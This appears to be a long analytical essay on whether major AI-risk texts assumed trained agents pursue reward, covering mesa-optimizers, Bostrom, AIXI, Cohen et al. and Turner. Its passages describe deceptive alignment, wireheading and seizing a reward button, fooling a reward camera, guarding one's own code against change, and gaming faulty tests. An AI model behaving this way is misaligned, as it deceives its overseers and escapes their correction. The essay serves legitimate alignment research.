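The 2007 essay doesn't mention AI. Its other examples are tools, such as a screwdriver, which doesn't reshape itself to fit the wrong screw because its purpose exists in the designer's mind and not in the metal. But Yudkowsky had already used the idea in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he wrote that evolution's ruthless motives are "nowhere represented in our cognition" and that humans can therefore be honest friends. Turner knew the 2007 essay, since he linked to it in his own. The 2007 essay is good evidence that people in this community knew the reasoning behind the non-reward claim long before 2022.

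### Did Yudkowsky apply the lesson to Hibbard's AI? (2008)

In August 2008, Yudkowsky returned in *Magical Categories* to Hibbard's proposal and to a story he had used against it before, which he warned might not be true. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network classified every photograph correctly, including 100 that the researchers had held back, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tanks had all been photographed on cloudy days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

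The point is that a finite set of labelled examples fits many different concepts, and he worked out how many. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept such as "smile" divides the pictures into those that fit and those that don't, which gives two options for every picture. In general, with *n* pixels and *k* different labelled pictures, the number of concepts that still fit is

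$$2^{\,2^n - k}$$

Four black-or-white pixels can form 16 pictures, and there are 65,536 ways to divide those pictures into two groups. After a teacher labels ten of the pictures, 64 ways still fit the labels. For pictures of realistic size, no feasible amount of labelling would noticeably reduce the number of ways. The concept a learner acquires therefore depends on how it generalizes, and Yudkowsky warned that it might not be the concept its users had in mind.

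This counting argument applies equally to goals, since many goals fit the same rewards, as with the red can. A defender of the "always held" claim can fairly say that Yudkowsky had published the main premise of the proxy claim by 2008, and had said as early as 2006 that the problem extends to reinforcement. He was more cautious about predictability than later proponents. He told Hibbard that the danger arises if people don't understand how the AI is classifying their examples, which leaves open the possibility that somebody might understand it.

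But he didn't use the argument to doubt that Hibbard's AI would want what its detector measured. He mocked the idea that one could train a classifier on good and bad things, "hook that up to an expected utility maximizer" and be done. A maximizer connected to a faulty detector pursues whatever the detector measures. Near the end he supposed that Hibbard had succeeded, so that the AI's concept covered exactly what Hibbard would call a smile. The AI would behave well while it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. In that scenario the AI has learned the concept correctly, and all the harm comes from its single-minded pursuit of a bad objective.

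Yudkowsky could have drawn another objection from the 2007 essay, that an AI reinforced by smiles might not end up wanting smiles at all. That objection appears in neither the emails nor *Magical Categories*, so these texts don't support the non-reward claim. They don't contradict it either if Hibbard meant "hard-wired" literally, because then the builders install a detector as the AI's values, and the AI pursues those values by construction, as AIXI does. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he would have liked to use AIXI as his example, but it would have taken too much space to introduce. If Hibbard instead meant that reinforcement would instil the values, the smiley-face argument does rely on the AI coming to seek its reward.

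### Base objectives and mesa-objectives (2019)

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) was the first of these texts to connect these ideas to modern machine learning. It examines what happens when a trained model is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well by some objective it represents. The paper calls the training process the *base optimizer* and the objective used to score the model during training the *base objective*. The trained model is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective it uses in its own search is its *mesa-objective*. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta" because, as Hubinger told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), the optimization happens one level below the expected one, not one level above.

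Scott Alexander explained the idea to a general audience in Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), three months before Turner's essay, and also started from evolution. In a passage he quoted again in Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, he wrote that evolution at first built in behaviours directly, such as growing towards light. Later it gave animals drives like hunger and left them to work out how to satisfy those drives. Evolution never instilled the behaviour of opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. A hungry person looking through the fridge has a mesa-objective, but a plant growing towards light doesn't, because it isn't searching for anything.

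The relation between the two levels can be written as a pair of nested searches:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

On the left, training selects the parameters θ whose resulting policy, or plan of action, scores best by the base objective, *O*_base. On the right, the model with parameters θ selects the policy it expects to do best by its own mesa-objective, *O*ₘₑₛₐ. Real training and real models only approximate these maxima. Training does not require *O*ₘₑₛₐ to equal *O*_base, because it can select any mesa-objective that leads to plans that score well in training.

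For the trash robot, REINFORCE is the base optimizer and the return is the base objective. If the robot plans its route by searching for ways to get trash into something red, its mesa-objective is trash in red containers. If it has only learned to roll towards red things and drop whatever it is holding, it has no mesa-objective, and the 2019 analysis doesn't apply to it.

Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimizer proxy-aligned when its objective differs from the base objective but correlates with it in training. They used cleaning robots to illustrate two ways this can happen. In *side-effect alignment*, pursuing the mesa-objective happens to serve the base objective. A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible leaves them clean, but if it were given a way to scatter the dust, it would do so and sweep again. In *instrumental alignment*, serving the base objective is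 a means to the mesa-objective. A robot that wants dust inside its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor while the floor is the easiest source of dust, but it may vacuum up the soil from a potted plant if given one.

These are learned proxies, unlike the smiley faces, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) gave the two problems separate names. *Outer alignment* means matching the base objective to the designers' intentions, and *inner alignment* means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. The smiley faces are a failure of outer alignment, and the red containers a failure of inner alignment.

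The paper therefore makes the non-reward claim and much of the proxy claim for machine learning systems in general, including those trained by reinforcement. But its analysis covers only trained models that are optimizers, and it was an open question when training would produce them. The paper also allows for a mesa-objective that robustly matches the base objective. In reinforcement learning, a model with such an objective could be a reward optimizer, so the paper claims only that trained agents need not want reward.

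They also described *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with a different goal understands that it is in training and scores well to stop training from changing that goal. Such a model seeks high reward while it is in training without valuing reward at all. A commenter on *Magical Categories* had sketched something similar in 2008. The commenter wrote that an AI that wanted as many smiles as possible would gain almost nothing from its programmers' smiles and would behave well mainly to trick them.

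Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's co-authors, gave a talk on the same work that summer and turned it into an informal essay. Its title, *Utility ≠ Reward*, is the plainest early statement of the non-reward claim. He distinguished a system that has been optimized from one that is itself optimizing, and the reward a system was trained on from the utility it pursues. He thought the danger came from the difference between that reward and that utility. He used "utility" and "reward" only as friendlier names for the mesa-objective and the base objective. Both are still objectives in this scheme, so the essay anticipates Turner's first sense much better than his second. Turner later stressed this difference to Mikulik's co-authors.

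### From tool to prediction (2020 to 2025)

Turner's second sense has a clearer forerunner in Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, a 2020 series of essays on why artificial general intelligence, or AGI, might be dangerous. Ngo called the ability to specify an objective function developers' most powerful tool for aligning an AGI. He wrote that its power comes from how samples drawn from the function shape the agent's motivations and thinking during training, not from defining what the agent wants. He therefore worried less about what the function's most extreme optimum would look like, because the agent would never encounter it in training.

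That is close to Turner's later account of reward. It also undercuts the smiley-face style of argument, which starts by asking what would happen if something maximized the objective. Ngo was writing about neural networks trained with reinforcement learning, among other methods, and he expected trouble from learned proxies. For example, gaining resources is useful in many training tasks, so training might lead an agent to want resources for their own sake. Of all the texts before 2022, his is the best evidence that at least one prominent AI risk proponent already thought about reward roughly as Turner later did.

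Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, later made the boldest version of the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". They write about large neural networks, which they describe as grown rather than built. They expect a mature AI's preferences to be complicated, practically impossible to predict, and almost certain not to match what people want, however developers train it. Returning to the example of the sweet tooth, they argue that nobody watching human evolution from outside could have predicted that humans would invent sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides practically no calories. MIRI's essay *The Problem*, also from 2025, makes a similar case more briefly, arguing that developers can't reliably instil the goals they intend and that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong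 ones.

This argument combines the non-reward claim with a strong proxy claim about learned proxies, and no step requires the AI to want reward. It states what MIRI now believes, so it answers critics who think MIRI's case depends on reward-seeking. It can't show what anyone believed before Turner's essay, because it came out three years later. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", published seven weeks before the essay, is better evidence of those earlier beliefs.

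### The missing benign-shaping claim

None of these authors claimed that reward would give AIs values that partly match the intended ones. Hibbard, arguing against Yudkowsky, came closest. He thought an AI would probably be friendly if it were reinforced by human happiness and by agreement with people about what happiness is. But he expected this because the AI would pursue its reinforcement, and that reinforcement would be good. The benign-shaping claim depends instead on reward leading the agent to care about the task itself.

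Yudkowsky's chess example from 2001 is closer to that mechanism. He wrote that if selection did change an AI's goals, it would probably produce an AI whose ultimate goal was to solve the problem in front of it. For a trash-collecting robot, that would be a good result up to a point. This did not reassure him, because he thought blind selection would also remove any concern for things the test didn't measure. An AI that wanted only to win at chess would have no reason to spare anyone who got in its way.

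Ngo described the right mechanism, but he treated the good result as something to work towards and didn't predict that ordinary training would achieve it. He wanted researchers to study how objective functions, together with the rest of the training setup, create pressure towards agents that think in desirable ways. Yudkowsky and Soares, writing after Turner and others had made the optimistic argument, expect ordinary training to fail.

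## The case that major AI risk texts assumed reward maximization

The best-known text in the critics' case is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that methods for solving reinforcement learning problems "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal" (p. 253). He added that this tends to lead to wireheading as the system becomes more intelligent, and concluded that reinforcement learning looked unpromising as a way to give an AI good values. Ten years later, Turner called the passage "nonsense" in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*.

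Turner's main objection was that reward in modern methods only controls how strongly training changes the network. He wrote in March 2024 that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally sought to maximize reward. He also thought that events had contradicted Bostrom's forecast, because reinforcement learning from human feedback had helped produce GPT-4 and had become one of the best available tools for aligning AI. But Bostrom was worried about systems intelligent enough to see how they could wirehead, and the good behavior of a 2024 chatbot is weak evidence about those.

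Turner also claimed that such errors in foundational texts had wasted tens of thousands of researcher-hours, and said that he had personally misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. To illustrate that kind of theorem, suppose a robot comes to a fork where the left path leads to one possible outcome and the right path leads to three. If someone assigns rewards to the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so there is a three in four chance that the policy that earns the most reward turns right. Roughly speaking, the optimal policy for most reward functions seeks power because power keeps more options open.

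The calculation is correct, but it describes optimal policies, so it applies to trained agents only if training produces a near-optimal policy for the reward. Turner had stopped believing that it does. Nobody can check his estimate of the hours other people lost. His account of his own work is better evidence, because he was an alignment researcher worried about AI risk and he says the assumption guided what he worked on.

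### Bostrom's reasons

Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom explained why he expected wireheading. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A reinforcement learning system often builds an *evaluation function*, which estimates how good each situation or action is. A backgammon program, for example, gradually gets better at judging board positions.
2. Better estimates change the system's beliefs about how to get what it wants, but they don't give it new final goals.
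3. Insofar as the system has a final goal, that goal never changes, and it is to maximize future reward.
4. Reward consists of particular inputs that the system receives from its environment.
5. A system with a sophisticated enough model of the world will realize that it can produce those inputs directly, so it is likely to wirehead.

The non-reward claim conflicts with step 3. By writing "insofar as", Bostrom allowed for a system with no final goal, but not for one whose final goal is to get trash into the can.

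However, a commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* pointed out that Bostrom was not describing REINFORCE. The trash robot could learn in the way he had in mind by keeping a table of the reward per minute it expects from each activity and always choosing the activity with the highest entry. After some practice, the entry for binning wrappers is 1, while the entry for pressing the button is 0 because the robot has never tried it. This robot chooses what to do by predicting reward, so Bostrom's description fits it much better than it fits a policy trained with REINFORCE.

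Even so, the robot won't wirehead yet, because nothing has raised the entry for the button. Suppose it accidentally leans on the button for a minute and collects a reward of 60. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry jumps to 30, and the robot starts choosing the button over wrappers. Step 5 is about robots that could work out what the button does from a model of the world, without needing the accident.

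Bostrom's argument is reasonable for a system that plans by predicting its own reward, but he wrongly described such systems as what reinforcement learning typically produces. In the same discussion, a defender of Turner noted that the paper introducing REINFORCE appeared in 1992, 22 years before *Superintelligence*, so Bostrom could have known about methods that don't fit his description.

A critical review of Turner's essay, also among the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, defends Bostrom differently. The reviewer took him to mean a system that keeps learning while it operates and maximizes long-term consequences. In the reviewer's view, people would want those properties in an AI that had to defend them against other AIs. The reviewer granted that deep learning often settles on a policy that doesn't maximize reward, but found little comfort in this. If an AI would be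 dangerous when its learning worked perfectly, the reviewer argued, it would be strange to rely on flaws in the learning to make it safe.

That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't defend step 3, because the reviewer's argument is about whether a system that falls short of maximizing reward would be safe, while Bostrom's was about what goal the system would have. The rocket comparison also assumes that departures from reward maximization are random errors. If they tend to move the agent towards the task it was practising, as the benign-shaping claim holds, they could make it safer.

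### How much of the book depends on this

Bostrom mostly discussed a different situation, in which a programmer wants to give an AI a worthwhile final goal, such as promoting happiness, and has to write a utility function that captures it. The danger is that the programmer writes the wrong one. He brought up reinforcement learning when discussing how to get values into an AI at all, which he called the value-loading problem. An online reading group devoted a session, *Superintelligence 20*, to this problem.

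One reader of the book made the point in an online discussion with someone who took all intelligent systems to be reward maximizers. The reader listed five of Bostrom's methods: writing the goals out explicitly, breeding many agents and keeping the good ones, reinforcement learning, and two more complicated schemes called associative value accretion and motivational scaffolding. On this reading, a reward maximizer is the special case of an AI whose explicit final goal is reward. An AI built by one of the other methods might have no reward signal.

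This reply defends most of the book against Turner's criticism. Bostrom rejected reinforcement learning partly because he thought it led to wireheading, so deleting the passage would remove an objection to one method without affecting his argument about badly chosen final goals. But the passage itself is still open to the criticism, because in the reader's summary, reinforcement learning means explicitly giving the AI the goal of maximizing reward, which is the assumption Turner was attacking.

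### AIXI, a reward maximizer by construction

Bostrom's picture of reinforcement learning resembles an older theoretical one. AIXI is an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and much of the formal work on wireheading starts from it. AIXI doesn't know what world it is in. It considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed so far, treats each program as a possible world, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then picks the plan with the highest expected reward:

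$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{q \in Q_h} 2^{-|q|}\, R(q,\pi)$$

Here π is a plan for what to do after every possible observation, and Q_h is the set of programs consistent with the agent's history, h. Program q is |q| bits long, and each additional bit halves the program's weight. R(q, π) is the total reward the plan would collect over some future period if q were the real world.

Suppose only two programs are left, a 10-bit one in which reward comes from trash in the can and a 13-bit one in which it comes from the button being down. The shorter program has eight times the weight. If the agent bins trash, it collects 10 under either program, because the trainers press the button when it succeeds. If it seizes the button, it gets 0 under the first program and 100 under the second. The weighted scores are 8 × 10 + 1 × 10 = 90 for binning trash and 8 × 0 + 1 × 100 = 100 for seizing the button.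 Between these two plans, AIXI chooses to seize the button, even though it considers the trash explanation eight times as likely.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculation. But its objective is certain, because the instruction to find the plan with the most reward is part of the agent. A policy trained with REINFORCE need not contain such an instruction.

According to a LessWrong wiki entry by Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), Yudkowsky had also argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not use that channel to train it to do what they wanted. He was right about AIXI, but his argument is weak evidence about whether he held the non-reward claim for trained networks.

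### From one idealized agent to reinforcement learning in general

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) extended the worry to any superintelligent system based on reinforcement learning. Its abstract starts from I. J. Good's theory of an intelligence explosion, in which extremely intelligent machines repeatedly improve themselves. How well human values fare afterwards would depend on the machines' goals. Dewey's first premise was that reinforcement learning, in the real world, can only be used to define "agents whose goal is to maximize expected rewards". He added that this goal doesn't match human goals, and inferred that machines based on reinforcement learning would come into conflict with people.

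The first premise is true of agents whose designers program them to maximize reward. For trained networks, it is a prediction that needs evidence. Dewey's conclusion was about machines "based on reinforcement learning", which naturally includes trained networks. If Dewey meant to include them, Turner's criticism applies, because the first premise then rules out trained agents with any other goal.

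In the same year, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* examined what an agent modelled on AIXI would do if it could tamper with its own inputs. They imagined a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's senses. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to output anything. A reward-maximizing agent would set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever.

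It would do this before it was certain that the box existed. Let *P* be the probability it gives to having such a box, and let *r̄* be the reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because the reward will be 1 if the box is real. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*) × 1, which generously assumes that an agent without a box gets the maximum reward by honest work. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

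$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time *P* passes 67%. If it expects 0.9, it might wait until about 91%.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others that don't seek reward. One is built to reach a fixed goal, another to predict its inputs correctly, and the third to learn as much as possible about its environment. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid relying on the box, because observations it invents teach it nothing about the outside world. The goal-seeking agent uses the box because its goal is defined by what it observes. For example, a trash robot whose goal was for its camera to show trash in the can would feed itself a picture of a full can.

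This second result complicates the dispute because an agent that wants something other than reward may still fool itself, depending on whether its goal concerns the world or its own inputs. The AI that Yudkowsky described in 2001 judges possible futures by whether the yard is actually clean, so it would have no use for the picture.

They also considered an environment that can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the original agent is a "simpleton" that always performs the same action and sets the box to output nothing useful. The reward-maximizing agent can then have the maximum reward for as long as its code survives, and loses it if the code changes. So its best policy is the same as that of an agent that cares only about survival. An AI that had wireheaded would have a reason to guard itself and whatever supplies its reward, so it would not necessarily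 be passive.

Ring and Orseau's conclusions hold for the agents they defined. They called these conclusions "statements" and their support "arguments" because not all of them had rigorous proofs. They never tried to show that training turns a network into one of these agents. Turner's criticism applies to anyone who cites their results as predictions about trained networks without arguing that it does.

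### An agent that has to guess what earns reward

The more recent *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) comes closer to learned systems, because it considers an advanced agent that has to work out its goal from experience. Cohen explained the idea on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, with a hypothetical magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the screen, software reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent learns how its actions affect the number and picks actions that increase it.

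This assumes away the problem of measuring how good the world is, but the agent still doesn't know whether reward depends on the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen, because the two numbers have always been the same. It could find out which is true by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera.

The test is worth trying even if the agent doubts it will work. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and honest work earns 0.6 per step. Spending one step on the test loses at most 0.6. If the camera's number determines the reward, the agent can leave the paper there and gain an extra 0.4 at each of the remaining 999 steps, or about 400. Even if the agent gives this hypothesis only a 1% probability, the expected gain is about 4.

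To get from this ambiguity to a catastrophe, the argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about its environment.
- It plans ahead and understands when an experiment is worth the cost.
- Nothing about the way it learns strongly favours the hypothesis its designers intended.
- Experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart are cheap.
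- It can act in varied enough ways that some method of taking over its reward probably exists.
- It can probably outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it.

An AI that could do very little would fail the fifth condition, but Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that internet access would make many complex actions available. The article compares trying to beat such an AI with trying to beat AlphaGo at Go.

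The third assumption seems the most doubtful for trained networks. A network might learn to care about the screen before it can think of the camera hypothesis, or it might never form hypotheses about its reward at all. The argument also makes a more basic assumption, that the agent chooses its actions to get whatever it has learned that reward depends on, without having to learn to want reward. In the podcast, Cohen built this assumption into his definition of reinforcement learning as the problem of writing a program that selects actions to maximize reward.

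Cohen and colleagues said that their conclusion rested on assumptions about an advanced agent planning in an unknown environment. They also discussed ways to avoid the problem, such as myopia, which means making an agent care only about its next reward. Cohen and Hutter were less cautious in a popular article for The Decoder, where they wrote that deploying "a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent" would likely be incompatible with humanity's continued survival. In the podcast, Cohen said that ChatGPT was trying to predict plausible words while also trying to maximize a reward signal. That remark is about a trained language model, and he might have meant it loosely, but taken literally it is the mistake that Turner described. Cohen knew about the objection by then, since Hear This Idea lists whether reward is really the optimization target among the episode's topics.

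### Bengio and other later examples

Other papers of the period described reinforcement learning in the same way. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines how an agent might change the computer program that calculates its reward, or influence the human feedback from which that program learns. It compares changing the program to experiments in which rats received electrical stimulation directly in the brain's pleasure centre. People can see how such shortcuts would raise reward, and the paper finds no principled reason why a future learning system "designed to maximize reward" could not see it too. That is true, but a system could see a shortcut without wanting to take it. A system designed to maximize reward has the motive by assumption, but someone would have to show that training had produced that motive in a trained policy.

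*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), a paper on the ethics built into machine learning, argues that because the mathematics of reinforcement learning involves maximizing something, an AI "will inevitably be seeking more and more rewards". This is the clearest example here of inferring what a trained agent will want from the definition of reinforcement learning. The paper is much less influential than *Superintelligence*, so it can't show what leading AI risk proponents believed.

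Yoshua Bengio is a more important example because he won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning and has considerable influence on AI policy. In a retrospective on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner reported that Bengio had made the same mistake in his slides for a talk at an alignment workshop. Turner challenged him during questions. According to Turner, Bengio was incredulous that anyone disagreed, and he hadn't changed his mind after they had talked and Turner had sent him the essay.

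Someone replied to Turner that he and Bengio might have been talking past each other, since both were right if Bengio was describing the training procedure and Turner the trained policy. Turner was fairly sure they hadn't been. He said Bengio had claimed that trained policies would by default maximize reward outside the situations they were trained in, and that the next slide cited the paper by Cohen and colleagues. Bengio later seemed to clarify or retreat, but Turner found this inconsistent with the slides.

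If Turner's account is right, assuming reward maximization was still respectable among prominent AI risk proponents after his essay came out. But his account is only one side of a disagreement, and Bengio's apparent retreat makes it hard to say exactly what Bengio believed.

Turner also suspected that some safety techniques depend on the assumption. His example was debate, in which AIs argue against each other and training rewards the winner. One commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* replied that some of the theoretical work does assume that each AI maximizes its chance of winning, but that debate makes sense as a training method without that assumption. Another commenter defended the assumption, arguing that if training increases reward and leads networks to learn how to learn, then strong enough agents will do best by finding out what earns reward in each new situation and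 pursuing it. Turner had asked for this kind of argument about what training would favour, and whether it is true depends on how networks develop.

### Describing the training or the trained system

Many of the disputed sentences can be read, like the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, as descriptions of what training is for. *Reward is enough* (2021), which argues that reward could be sufficient to produce general intelligence, refers to agents that learn by trial and error "to maximise reward". Turner quoted a similar 1996 sentence by Michael Littman. He guessed that the convention went back to control theorists of the 1950s, who reasonably talked about minimizing cost, and that Bostrom repeated it in 2014 as if it were a fact about what trained systems want.

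The innocent reading doesn't work for Bostrom's passage, because he went straight from a system that seeks to maximize reward to a tendency to wirehead, and a training procedure can't wirehead. That reading works better for people who understood the formula but reasoned badly about the policies it produces. A commenter who joined the field around 2016 recalled colleagues explaining that policy gradient methods give more weight to attempts that earned high reward, which is Turner's own account of reward. The commenter thought people still confused a policy that training has optimized for reward with one that is optimal for reward. An optimal policy might well wirehead, since that would score higher than doing the task as intended, but training doesn't necessarily find that policy.

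The same commenter recalled that people gave several reasons for studying optimal agents. MIRI researchers said they needed to understand ideal agents first, and others thought optimal behaviour was a better guide to powerful future systems than the weak systems of the day. Some of the most admired programs of the time, such as AlphaGo, also included a search for actions with high predicted value. These reasons make the assumption understandable, but also make it harder to deny that people relied on it.

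Turner and another commenter disagreed about whether even AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is a reward maximizer. Turner argued that AlphaZero's neural network learned to judge positions from past reward, so the whole system might pursue something that had only correlated with reward, such as capturing pieces. The other commenter answered that deeper search corrects these errors because it eventually reaches the end of the game, where the true result is known. Programs of this type would give up pieces or territory when they were ahead to make victory safer, since they earned reward for winning and no extra reward for winning by a larger margin.

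That behaviour is good evidence that such programs pursue victory rather than the proxies Turner mentioned. It can't show that they would wirehead, because reward and victory are the same thing in their model of the game. The model includes the board and pieces, but not the computer where the score is recorded.

Turner's charge therefore fits Bostrom's general statement about reinforcement learning, Dewey's statement if he meant it to cover trained systems, and Bengio's talk if Turner reported it correctly. It fits some of Cohen's public remarks better than his paper, and it doesn't fit Ring and Orseau. The "always held" claim is false if it includes Bostrom, who published the opposite view in one of the field's most influential books. But none of these texts shows that Yudkowsky's evolution analogy or the 2019 work on mesa-optimizers depended on reward-seeking.

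The arguments about explicit maximizers could also become more relevant to real systems. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a new generation of agents that would learn mainly by reinforcement. A response, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with them that powerful future AIs may have more in common with MuZero than with language models. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, learns to predict reward and uses those predictions to plan. Silver and Sutton thought they knew roughly how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare, but the response strongly disagrees.

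## Whether trained agents can come to value reward

People who always believed that trained agents do not pursue reward deserve credit only if they were right. The definitional form of the claim is secure, because the policy gradient formula contains no instruction to want anything. Whether the default form and the prediction are true depends on what networks learn. In 2022 people argued about this mostly from theory, but now there are also experiments on language models.

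### Turner's argument from 2022

Turner's main example in *Reward is not the optimization target* is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which then identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *credit assignment*. If the person had been thinking that the pizza shop was nearby or that it would be fun to see friends, and not about reward, their interest in pizza and friends grows stronger. But if they had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, they would come to care more about reward itself. Turner thought this was the most direct way to become a reward optimizer, and it requires an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

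On this account, the trash robot learned to bin wrappers while its network was processing wrappers and cans, so when it later finds out what the button does, it has no habit of acting to get the button pressed. Turner added that a robot that wants trash in the can has a reason to leave the button alone. It can foresee that pressing the button would make it more likely to press the button again, and that it would then bin less trash. A robot with this foresight might also protect its goal from trainers who want to change it.

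Turner argued that training selects equally for reward and for whatever always accompanies it, such as the red can, and he expected an agent to settle on one of these other things before it could settle on reward. This was his answer to the obvious objection that training selects for reward and should therefore produce agents that want it. He also considered whether a robot might think early on that binning trash will lead to reward, and have that thought strengthened. He replied that one might as well ask why a robot in a blue room wouldn't think that binning trash will lead to the wall being blue.

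That comparison isn't quite fair to the objection. Unlike the wall's color, reward depends on what the robot does, so a robot that could predict reward would sometimes choose better.

Turner also had to deal with convergence theorems, which prove that under certain conditions a reinforcement learning algorithm ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. His example was value iteration, which keeps a table of how much each situation is worth and repeatedly updates every entry:

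$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

V(s) is the estimated worth of situation s, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a there, and s′ is the situation that follows. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the button gives a reward of 100, once. The first round of updates assigns a value of 100 to standing beside the button. The next assigns 90 to being one step away, then 81 to two steps, and eventually about 59 to five steps. Binning a wrapper at every step forever is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A robot five steps away will therefore head for the button, even if it has only ever binned trash.

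Value iteration can do this because it starts with a model of what every action leads to. An agent that learns from experience gets a similar guarantee only if it keeps trying every action in every situation, and Turner pointed out that a real agent that did so would soon die. He wrote that if the theorems applied to people, a person's learning algorithm could force them to cross the world to take cocaine.

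Turner was right that the theorems don't show that real agents will seek reward. They don't show that agents won't seek it either, because an agent may come across its reward mechanism without trying everything. He advised keeping the reward button away from the robot until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

He also allowed that trained agents might come to value reward. He thought humans are probably reinforcement learners, and that some of them value reward strongly. He noted that if an AI learns many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens the skills it requires, but all of them might strengthen thoughts about reward.

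### Networks that learn to track reward

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, objected that Turner's argument covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. He also thought the argument failed for those agents, because a model-free method such as REINFORCE can train a network that does its own learning and planning.

Branwen's example uses two options, left and right, and at first only left gives reward. One network takes no input and outputs a choice. Training with REINFORCE makes it choose left. If training then stops and only right gives reward, the network keeps choosing left. Branwen agreed that reward is not this network's target.

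REINFORCE also trains the other network in the same way, but this one is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one step to the next, and it receives a record of its past rewards. If someone freezes its parameters and swaps the options, it chooses wrongly a few times, gets no reward, and then abruptly switches to the rewarded option without further training. In Branwen's explanation, the network has learned the equivalent of a statistical model of its environment, including how likely a swap is.

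Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose the good option fails 20% of the time and the bad one 80%, so each failure is four times as likely if the options have been swapped. If the network starts out treating a swap as a thousand-to-one event, then after five failures in a row the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{swap})}{P(\text{no swap})} = \frac{1}{1000} \times 4^5 \approx 1.02$$

A swap is now slightly more likely than not, so the network should change.

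This example shows that a model-free training method doesn't imply that the trained network has only fixed habits. But the recurrent network receives its rewards as input, whereas the trash robot may never see the button go down. The network also has no task apart from getting the reward, so it never has to choose between the two. Its behaviour shows that a trained policy can pursue reward, but not that it would abandon some other task to do so.

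Branwen acknowledged that the reverse also happens, since planning takes a lot of computation and a planner can learn less demanding habits that ignore reward. He wrote that what a network learns depends on the system, its environment and how much training it gets. Elsewhere he was less careful, and said that reward is the target for humans and language models and that this is why models hack their rewards. As with the lid-sensor robot, specification gaming alone can't establish that reward is the target.

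Humans are a difficult case for both sides. They plan, but many say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a simulated life of perfect experiences. A commenter with a background in cognitive neuroscience argued that people pursue reward, but badly. In the commenter's view, someone deciding whether to enter the machine vividly imagines the family they would leave behind, and that prospect outweighs many pleasant but less vivid ones. The commenter expected more capable agents to pursue reward more strictly, but wasn't sure how anyone could test whether humans pursue reward.

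### What training favours when several motives score equally well

If networks can learn either kind of motive, we need a way to predict which they will learn. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) proposed starting with how strongly training would favour each motive. They define a motivation as anything in the network that makes the AI more likely to take actions it expects to lead to a particular result. Training strengthens a motivation if the behaviour it causes leads to that motivation being selected, usually by earning reward.

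They considered a coding agent whose reward adds the number of tests passed to a score from a reward model. If one of ten tests is wrong, an agent that only wants to write correct code passes nine, while an agent that wants reward works out what the faulty test expects and passes all ten. So if the reward has flaws, an agent with the motive the developers intended doesn't get the highest reward.

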